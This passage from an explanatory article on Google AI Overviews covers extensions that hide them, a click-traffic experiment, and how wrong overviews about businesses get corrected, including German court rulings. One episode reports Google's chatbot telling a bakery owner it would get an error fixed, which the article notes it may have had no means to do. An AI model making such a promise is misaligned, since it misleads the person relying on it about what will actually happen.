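If the festival hadn't posted a 2027 programme yet, the user would be right to conclude that the time isn't public. Last year's time of 6 pm would be a reasonable guess for choosing a hotel, but not for deciding when to leave home.

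The round trip takes four hours, so she also phones the organisers that morning. Someone in the festival office may know about a snow delay to the parade before anyone updates the website. She takes the number from the festival's site, not from an overview, because scammers plant false numbers for overviews to pick up.

Checking a library's hours doesn't require all of these steps. The library's own page or its listing is enough, with a quick look for holiday hours. Legal dates deserve more care, so readers should open the agency's current rules, make sure the document isn't a proposal, and find their own region in it. Checking for a proposal would have caught the Idaho hunter's wrong date, and checking the region would have caught Christina Weaver's wrong snipe date.

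Checking a recipe one fact at a time doesn't work, because a merged recipe can take every figure from a real page and still fail. The cook should open one complete recipe and follow all of it, including the tin size, even when the AI version carries a food writer's name, as the Gallaghers' key lime pie did. If two recipes both look good, choosing one is safer than averaging them.

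## How do extensions that hide overviews work, and what do users gain or lose?

A browser extension, a small program that changes how a browser works or displays pages, can hide Google's overviews and leave the rest of the results page in place. The Web filter cannot do this. In a randomised experiment, people who searched with overviews hidden visited far more websites and were just as satisfied with Google. The researchers did not test whether these people got more accurate answers.

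### Ways to remove an overview

A web page consists of nested boxes, and many of them have labels in the page's code. The simplest extensions use a style rule, an instruction in CSS, the language that controls how a page looks. Norbert Landsteiner published this one in August 2025, in masswerk's *How to Get Rid of Google AI Overview in Firefox (and Safari)*:

```css
div[data-subtree="mfc"] { display: none !important; }
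```

The first part selects every box with the label `data-subtree="mfc"`, which then included the overview. The second part hides those boxes, overriding Google's own style rules, and the results below move up. Landsteiner didn't know whether other parts of the page shared the label, so the rule may have hidden more than the overview. Firefox and the desktop version of Safari let users add a rule like this without an extension, but Chrome no longer does.

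A script can look for the words "AI Overview" instead of a label in the code, then hide the box around them. In outline:

```
whenever Google adds something to the page:
    for each heading that reads "AI Overview":
        find the box that holds the heading and the summary
        if that box contains no ordinary results:
            hide it
```

The script has to keep running because the overview can load after the rest of the page. On a slow connection, the overview may appear briefly before the script hides it, as EndermanLabs warns in *GoogleAiRemover*. The script also needs the overview's heading in every language it supports. Grivi's *DeSlop*, an extension with four users on Firefox, covers nine languages. It stops at the edge of each ordinary result to avoid removing one by mistake.

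Ad blockers can also hide overviews by using a filter list, a set of rules that someone else maintains. In February 2026 EasyList's *Anti AI Suggestions* had a rule that hid a box on Google's page only if the box contained the words "AI Overview". This condition keeps the rule from hiding other content if Google reuses the box, but it also means the rule won't work for someone who uses Google in German. The list is set to expire after nine days, so a repaired rule may take that long to reach everyone.

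The last method redirects each search by adding udm=14 to its address, so that Google returns its Web results page. DeSlop offers this as an option. GoogleAiRemover has a mode that instead adds "-ai" to every search, which has the same drawback as typing it by hand.

### Why Google may still write the summary

Style rules, scripts and filter lists all act on a page after it reaches the browser. Tom's Guide's *Tired of Google’s AI Overviews?* notes that one popular extension changes only the display, not Google's search system. Google may therefore still generate and send the summary, and count the search as one that showed an overview.

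Some extensions redirect the browser to a page that has no overview, so Google has no obvious reason to generate one. This matters to people who object to the computing power that overviews use. Extensions that only hide the overview have the advantage of keeping Google's panels, such as the one with a shop's hours.

### Why extensions stop working

Landsteiner's rule lasted about two months. In October 2025 he added a note that Google had changed the label and the rule no longer worked. *Block Google A.I. "Overview"*, a guide to writing filters, explains that Google scrambles the names in its code, which makes it hard to find one that will last. Different guides and extensions have identified the overview in at least five ways:

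| Source of the rule | Label it relied on |
| --- | --- |
| masswerk | `data-subtree="mfc"` |
| DeSlop | `m-x-content` |
| EasyList | `Odp5De` |
| *Block Google A.I. "Overview"* | `data-mcpr` |
| Built In | `hdzaWe` |

When a rule for hiding overviews fails, users of the ad blocker uBlock Origin can use its element picker to click on the overview and create a new rule, as Built In's *How to Hide Google AI Overviews From Your Search Results* recommends. Users of an ordinary extension have to wait for its developer to release an update.

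An extension that hides too much is harder to notice than one that has stopped working, because the overview comes back when an extension stops working. In June 2026 a reviewer quoted in ExtScope's *Hide Google AI Overviews* wrote that the extension worked well but also removed Google's "did you mean" suggestions. Without them, someone who misspells the name of a village could end up reading about a different village.

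### Three popular extensions

Avram Piltch, then an editor at the technology site Tom's Hardware, wrote the extension Bye Bye, Google AI on a Saturday afternoon in 2024. In the Tom's Hardware article *Google is killing the web with AI Overviews*, he objected to the overviews' harm to publishers and to their errors. He had asked Google whether it was Friday and got the reply "No, today is not Friday. Today is Friday, May 30, 2025."

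Piltch's extension uses style rules to hide overviews by default, and it can also hide videos, discussions, shopping results and ads. It requires maintenance. According to the update notes in geekinchief's *Bye Bye, Google AI*, the extension's page in the official Chrome store, Piltch had to release fixes when Google began to place some overviews in the middle of the page, and again when the option to hide videos sometimes removed other material from pages about people.

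Hide Google AI Overviews, by a developer who uses the name Zbarnz, has a narrower purpose. The release notes for version 1.5 list new "language patterns" for German, Japanese and other languages, which suggests that the extension finds overviews by searching for their heading. *Hide Google AI Overviews and Mode*, listed on the Chrome Web Store, is a separate extension by a different developer.

All three are open source, so anyone can read their code. The user counts in the table come from the official Chrome and Firefox stores.

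| Extension | What it hides | Main method | Users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bye Bye, Google AI | Overviews, and other sections if the user chooses | Style rules | 100,000 on Chrome, March 2026 |
| Hide Google AI Overviews | Overviews | Apparently a search for the heading | 40,000 on Chrome, November 2024; 38,115 on Firefox, October 2025 |
| Hide Google AI Overviews and Mode | Overviews, AI Mode buttons and AI suggestions under "People Also Ask" | Style rules | 100,000 on Chrome, about March 2026 |

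The Chrome user count for Hide Google AI Overviews is old. It comes from a copy of the extension's store page, Chrome Web Store's *Hide Google AI Overviews*, whose latest reviews date from November 2024. A later copy shows more than twice as many ratings but no user count. ExtScope, an independent site that tracks extensions, listed 100,000 users in July 2026, so the two counts probably differ because the extension grew. The Firefox count comes from the extension's page on Mozilla's site, Zbarnz's *Hide Google AI Overviews*.

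The Chrome counts also look rounded. ExtScope recorded no change from 100,000 over a week in July, and ExtScope's *Bye Bye, Google AI* shows the same unchanged figure for that extension in early June. User counts also include people whose extension has stopped working. One reviewer of Hide Google AI Overviews complained in June that the overview was "still there" after more than two weeks.

### Phones

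These extensions are mainly for computers. Tom's Hardware reported in 2025 that Chrome doesn't support extensions on Android or iPhones. Firefox on Android supports some, which Mozilla lists in a separate catalogue. People who look up a shop's hours on the way there are therefore less likely to have such an extension than people at a desk.

### Permissions and privacy

An extension can hide part of a Google page only if the browser lets it work on that page. On Firefox, Hide Google AI Overviews requires permission to "Access your data for sites in the google.com domain", along with 186 other Google domains for different countries. The wording also covers Gmail and Google Calendar, whose addresses end in google.com.

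There is no evidence that this extension reads anyone's email. Its developer has declared that it doesn't collect data, and programmers can inspect the public code. But GoogleAiRemover and DeSlop request access only to `www.google.com` and a few of its national versions, so hiding an overview doesn't require the wider permission. Even the narrower permission can expose every search a person makes on Google, including those about their health or money.

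Browser extensions can record much of what a user does online. With participants' consent, the extension in the experiment described below logged the addresses they visited, their clicks, how far they scrolled and how long they stayed on each page. It also checked their previous 20 days of browsing and required access to Chrome's private browsing mode. Google had reviewed it for security and compliance and accepted it into the Chrome store, so being in the store doesn't mean that an extension collects little data.

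Open code reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because most users can't read the code and an update may change what the extension does long after they installed it. Someone who already trusts an ad blocker can add a filter to it that hides overviews, and anyone can set udm=14 in the browser's own settings. Neither option gives a new developer access to the user's searches.

### The Agarwal and Sen experiment

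Saharsh Agarwal of the Indian School of Business and Ananya Sen of Carnegie Mellon University tested what happens when people search without overviews. They recruited Americans through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. The 1,065 participants used Chrome on a desktop computer and had Google as their main search engine. Each took part for two weeks between January 7 and February 10, 2026.

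Agarwal and Sen (2026) describe one such extension in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, the April version of their paper. It randomly assigned 396 people to see Google as usual, 374 to see it without overviews, and 295 to be sent to AI Mode whenever they searched. For the group without overviews, it removed each overview as the page loaded and moved the results up to fill the gap. Over 95% of people in the first two groups either noticed no change to their search pages or weren't sure.

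Agarwal and Sen revised the paper in June. The table gives the revised results, as reported by PPC Land, for searches where Google supplied an overview.

| | Overview shown | Overview hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clicks on unpaid links to other websites, per search | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Searches with no such click | 73% | 54% |

*The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that overviews reduced clicks by 39.8% and increased searches without a click by 34.5%. The 34.5% is a relative increase. Out of every 100 searches with an overview, about 19 more ended without a visit to another website. Some reports still use the April figures of 38% and 33%.

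The overviews probably caused this. On searches where Google supplied no overview, the two groups clicked about equally often. Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren’t Lower Quality* also reports that when the researchers switched people's assignments after the first two weeks, people who began to see overviews clicked less, and people who stopped seeing them clicked more.

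In the earlier browsing data that Chapekis and colleagues analysed, people clicked ordinary results about half as often when a page had an overview. In the experiment, the share of searches with a click was 27% with overviews and 46% without, a relative drop of 41%. The similar drops suggest that overviews explain much of the difference in the browsing data.

The participants in the experiment may have been unusually ready to click, which would make its absolute rates higher than those in the wider population. In the April version, about 40% of all searches in the group with overviews led to a visit to another website. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) reports 31.1% for Google searches in a much larger sample of American desktop users from October 2024 to July 2025, though the two studies count visits differently.

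The effect came almost entirely from overviews at the top of the page. Hiding one that appeared lower down made no measurable difference. Google chooses where to put each overview, though, so the searches in the two positions may differ in other ways. The effect was clear when people were looking for information, but not when they were trying to reach a particular website or buy something, where the samples were smaller.

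### What the participants gained and lost

The study measured little harm from hiding the overviews. People without them didn't search more often. In the April version, those who stayed for the full two weeks made about 7.6 more clicks on the affected searches than people with overviews, or roughly one every two days. The extra visits weren't obviously wasted, since in both groups about 18% of visits ended within ten seconds and around four in ten clicks that opened in the same tab led back to the results.

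Satisfaction didn't change. Both groups gave Google average scores of about 4 out of 5 for overall satisfaction, the quality of its information and how easily they found things. Agarwal and Sen conclude that overviews draw visits away from other websites without measurably improving the user's experience.

That is a fair reading of the survey, but the participants hadn't chosen to hide overviews, and hardly any noticed they were gone. People who find overviews irritating enough to install an extension may well enjoy searching more without them. Others may save a few seconds on each search but rate Google no differently after two weeks.

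The group sent to AI Mode was much less happy, with scores about a point lower on all three questions, even though the people who disliked it most had probably left. Some participants tried to avoid AI Mode by installing other extensions that added udm=14 to their searches.

### Does hiding overviews lead to more right answers?

Agarwal and Sen asked people how good Google's information seemed rather than checking whether it was correct. In Bink and colleagues' medical experiment, a wrong overview hardly affected people's confidence, so a satisfaction survey could easily miss a difference in accuracy.

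That experiment tested only wrong overviews, and Oumi's test of real ones didn't compare them with links alone. Neither can show whether hiding all overviews would lead to more right answers.

A simple calculation shows why the missing comparison matters. Let n be the share of people who find the right answer without an overview, r the share who do so with a right overview, and w the share who do so with a wrong one. If e is the share of overviews that are wrong, hiding them all produces more right answers only when:

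e > (r − n) / (r − w)

In the first row below, n and w come from Bink and colleagues' results, and r is assumed. All the values in the second row are assumed.

| Question | No overview (n) | Right overview (r) | Wrong overview (w) | Hiding helps if more than this share are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A disputed medical treatment | 66% | 90% | 43% | 51% |
| A shop's closing time, with a correct panel on the page | 95% | 99% | 40% | 7% |

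For the medical question, hiding overviews would do more harm than good unless about half of them were wrong, because many people also get the answer wrong when they use plain links. For the shop, hiding overviews would help once 7% of them were wrong, because the panel already gives nearly everyone the right answer. Hiding overviews therefore makes most sense when the rest of the page has a reliable answer.

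Studies of source quality don't settle whether users gain by hiding overviews. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) reports that AI search linked to fewer highly credible sources and more low-credibility ones than traditional search did, but the comparison by Xu and colleagues had mixed results. Even a credible site can also leave an old page online.

The calculation also assumes that the ordinary results are equally good whether the overview is right or wrong. Often they won't be, because both depend on Google's ranking systems. If the top result is last year's festival programme, the overview may give the old date, and a person who clicks on the link may make the same mistake. Users would then gain less from hiding the overview than the table suggests, although someone on the festival's page can at least look for a year beside the date.

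## How does a wrong answer get corrected?

Hiding overviews protects only the person who hides them. For a wrong answer to disappear for everyone, Google has to change it or someone has to change the web pages behind it, and somebody usually has to notice the error first.

### The bakery in Millbank

In July 2026, customers at Anna Mae's Bakery and Restaurant in Millbank, Ontario, began asking whether it was closing. Amanda Herrfort, the owner, told CTV News that the questions confused her because nobody there had discussed closing. On July 18, she got a screenshot of a Google AI overview that gave July 31 as the bakery's last day. According to CBC News' *Owner of Ontario bakery ‘panicked’* (2026), the AI had mistaken her business for a bakery of the same name in Illinois that was closing.

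Herrfort could easily have missed the error. She told CTV that searching for the bakery's name and website brought up normal results that didn't mention a closure.

She started an online campaign to deny the rumour, but customers still emailed, phoned and came in to ask about it, according to PPC Land's account of her interview with CBC News. She could correct the rumour for those customers, but not for a tourist who read the overview and chose another restaurant without contacting her.

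Herrfort then wrote to Google's AI that she was the owner, that the bakery was not closing, and that Google seemed to have confused it with the one in Illinois. The AI agreed that the mistake could be "detrimental" and promised to get it fixed. By the time CTV reported the story, the search results appeared to be correct.

The evidence doesn't establish PPC Land's claim that the message led to the correction. A chatbot can promise something it has no means to do, and neither report describes any sign that the message reached anyone at Google. Herrfort's campaign had also put new statements online that the bakery was staying open, and reporters had asked Google about the error, so either could have prompted the correction. The wrong answer may also have disappeared by chance, since overviews change so much between searches.

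Google gave CBC News its usual defence, that the "vast majority" of overviews meet its standards and that overviews are about as accurate as other search features. It added that some mistakes are likely among billions of daily searches, and that problems can arise when the web lacks high-quality information on a topic. Google also said it uses examples of such mistakes to improve overviews broadly.

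That explanation is only partly convincing. Probably no one had posted online that the Millbank bakery would still be open in August, because businesses don't announce that until a rumour starts. But the bakery's website and a genuine closing announcement from Illinois were online, and Google's software combined the two.

Businesses get no notice when an overview describes them wrongly. News 5 Cleveland reported that sales at the Viridian Bookshop in Willoughby, Ohio, had been falling for weeks before a customer told co-owner Chanel Bush that an AI summary listed the shop as permanently closed. The summary gave its address as 4041 Erie Street, but the shop is at 4081. Bush could only speculate about the cause, and sales can fall for other reasons.

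### Reporting the error to Google

Anyone who sees a wrong overview can click the thumbs-down button and add a short explanation. A separate "Report" link is for harmful or unsafe content. The search-marketing agency Stan Ventures recommends that the explanation name the false claim, give the correct information, and link to a page that supports it. For the bakery, a useful comment might have been: "Anna Mae's in Millbank, Ontario, is not closing on July 31. That is a different bakery, in Illinois." The link could go to Anna Mae's website.

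Stan Ventures also thinks Google is more likely to review an error if several people report it in specific terms. Its evidence is case studies from the search-marketing trade, so this is reasonable advice but not an established fact. Saving a screenshot with the exact search words and the date is also worthwhile.

Formal complaints can be slow too. Lawyers for the two publishers whom overviews had linked to scams first wrote to Google on February 2, 2026, and also emailed the letter, according to the Munich judgment in their case (LG München I, 2026). Google replied the same day that it couldn't process complaints sent to that email address, and directed them to an online form.

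The publishers submitted the form, but a search on February 10 still produced a similar overview. On February 24 Google asked for more information.

Later overviews no longer contained the accusations. One included a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company mentioned in similar contexts. Adding such a warning is better than only deleting the false claim, because it addresses the confusion that caused it. Google attributed the change to machine learning, but it had given no binding promise, and the court could not rule out that Google's algorithms would produce the same claims again.

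### What a business can change

A business that finds a mistake about itself in an overview should first check its Google listing, called a Business Profile, which it can edit. The mistake may have come from an old phone number or missing holiday hours there. But an overview can contradict a correct listing, and PPC Land notes that a well-kept profile doesn't stop an overview from including facts about another business with the same name.

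The next step is to open the overview's links and find the page with the error. If it is an old page on the firm's own site, the owner can update or delete it. If it belongs to a directory or a local newspaper, the owner can ask for a correction. If every page is accurate, as seems to have been the case with the two bakeries, the owner can publish a clear statement, such as "Anna Mae's in Millbank, Ontario, is open and has no connection with the bakery in Illinois." That would give the search step a page that directly answers the question.

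Negative facts often need to be stated explicitly. The search consultant Shotland, in *What Can You Do When Google’s AI Overviews Make S*@% Up*, describes an online shop whose customers wanted to see their international purchase history. The overview told them to look in their account on the shop's website, but the site had no way to show it. Companies tend to write help pages about what customers can do, so a page explaining that something isn't possible may fill a data void.

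One software firm, Feature Upvote, got a wrong answer about its API corrected. An API lets other programs exchange data with the firm's product. Semrush's *How Feature Upvote fixed Google’s wrong AI Overview answer* reports that the correction took days and that the overview then confirmed that the firm has an API.

Semrush, a marketing company, sells tools for tracking how AI systems describe brands, so it benefits when readers believe that businesses can fix these errors. We also can't tell from one success how many other firms tried and failed. This was a fairly easy case because the fact is stable and the firm is the obvious authority on it. A correction that takes days is fast enough for an error about a software feature, but it would come too late for an error about a concert tonight.

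### What an event organiser can change

An organiser's main task is to make this year's page easy to distinguish from last year's. The title should include the year, and the date and start time should appear together in ordinary text, with the full name of the place. Keeping the current programme at the same web address every year also helps, because old links from newspapers and tourist sites then lead to the new date. Old programmes can move to an archive, clearly marked as past.

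Structured data can repeat these facts in labelled fields. For the fictional Larkford parade, three fields would do most of the work:

| Field | Value | Error it could prevent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `startDate` | `2027-02-13T17:00-05:00` | Giving last year's date or the wrong time zone |
| `location` | Larkford, Indiana | Confusing it with a Larkford in another state |
| `eventStatus` | `EventScheduled` | Announcing a parade that the organisers have cancelled |

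The `-05:00` means that local time is five hours behind Coordinated Universal Time, the world's reference time. If snow stops the parade, the organisers should change the last field to `EventCancelled` and announce the cancellation at the top of the page. They should not delete the page, because searches might then find only older pages and blogs that still announce the event.

None of this guarantees that Google will give the right answer. The labels help only if its software reads them and gives them more weight than conflicting text elsewhere. But the changes take little work, and they also help people who click through to the page.

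### Repairing one answer or a kind of error

If the overview about Anna Mae's is now correct, Google has fixed that answer, but this is little evidence that it has fixed the same error for other businesses that share a name. To do that, its software would have to check which town a fact belongs to before using it. One could test such a fix by collecting a few hundred pairs of businesses with the same name in which only one has closed, then searching for the one that is still open.

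Google's statement to CBC News suggests that it aims for the second kind of repair, and it also argued for broad fixes after the glue-on-pizza episode. There is no public measure of how well this has worked. In April 2025 an overview gave search specialist Lily Ray's age as nine because it had mixed up details about her and her dog. The German publishers found their case of mistaken identity in January 2026, and the bakery's followed in July. Google had therefore not eliminated these errors, though they may have become much rarer. Date errors also came back in a new form after Google fixed the answer to "Is it 2025?"

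Even one repaired answer is hard to confirm. If the wrong version still appeared in about a tenth of searches, as it did for a while with "Is it 2025?", the owner would need to run the search 29 times for a 95% chance of seeing it. Varying the wording also makes sense, since "Anna Mae's hours" and "is Anna Mae's closing" may lead to different pages.

### The opt-out for websites

Since the summer of 2026, Google has been introducing a control that lets website owners keep their content out of AI Overviews and AI Mode. Britain's competition regulator had ordered Google to let publishers leave the AI features without losing their search ranking, and Google planned to offer the controls worldwide (Stan, 2026, *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers*). The setting is in Search Console, Google's tool for website owners (Maxwell, 2026, *Google to Add Clearer Sources In AI Searches*),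 and was rolling out by August 1 (Southern, 2026, *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now*).

The control limits which sites' pages Google may use but not which subjects an overview may cover, so it isn't a reliable remedy for false statements. PPC Land reports that the control removes a site's content from the AI features within one to two days and doesn't stop Google from training models on that content. If Herrfort had used it, Google could still have written about her bakery from the Illinois announcement, directories and news reports, but not from her own website, which is probably the best evidence that the bakery was open.

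The opt-out suits a publisher who objects to Google using its work. A food writer might choose it to stop overviews merging her recipes with others, although an overview could still build a recipe from other sites. For an organiser worried about an outdated programme, correcting the page is better than withdrawing the whole site.

### What the German courts decided

German courts disagree about whether Google is responsible for what its overviews contain. The first important ruling came from Frankfurt on September 10, 2025. A group of surgeons objected to an overview about penis enlargement, and the court rejected their application because the text as a whole was "ultimately not false", PPC Land reports. But the judges accepted that Google could in principle be liable for an objectively incorrect overview. heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI* explains that the reasoning rests on competition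 law, so it gives companies, rather than ordinary readers, a way to challenge an overview.

On May 28, 2026, the Munich court issued an injunction for the two publishers that bars Google from repeating most of the disputed claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The court treated the overviews as Google's own statements because the AI had organised the material in its own words and made claims that none of the linked pages contained. It also reasoned that Google can check an overview against its sources without contacting the people who wrote them.

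The court was also concerned that victims of less obvious falsehoods might have no remedy if Google only had to act on obvious violations. The publishers couldn't sue the linked websites over a claim those websites had never made.

Google disagreed and announced an appeal, describing the case as one about "specific and narrow errors", according to The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable*. It can also cite a more favourable ruling from early June, in which a Berlin court treated overviews as a "new search result format", according to The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format*. That interpretation would leave Google with only limited, indirect liability. The Berlin case concerned perfume trademarks, not false accusations, so the two decisions may be easier to reconcile than they first appear.

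These rulings offer little to someone who gets a wrong concert time. The Munich publishers relied on a right that protects a company's own reputation. If an overview gives 8 pm for a concert that starts at 7, someone who arrives late has lost the price of a ticket, but the false statement wasn't about them. The concert hall could argue that the statement was about its event, but a wrong start time is hardly an accusation against the hall.

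In the Munich case, the court made Google justify the damaging factual claims, such as the one that the publishers kept demanding money from customers who had already paid. The court did not consider the claim that they worked with a debt collector damaging enough to shift the burden of proof, and it refused to ban that claim because the publishers hadn't shown it was false. A concert hall could easily prove its start time, but it would still have to show that the mistake had violated one of its legal rights.

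An injunction would also come too late. The Munich court issued its decision almost four months after the publishers' first complaint. The decision only prohibits future statements, so a similar one wouldn't get a concertgoer who arrived late a refund. The concertgoer can do more good by telling the concert hall, which may be able to correct the page before the next performance.
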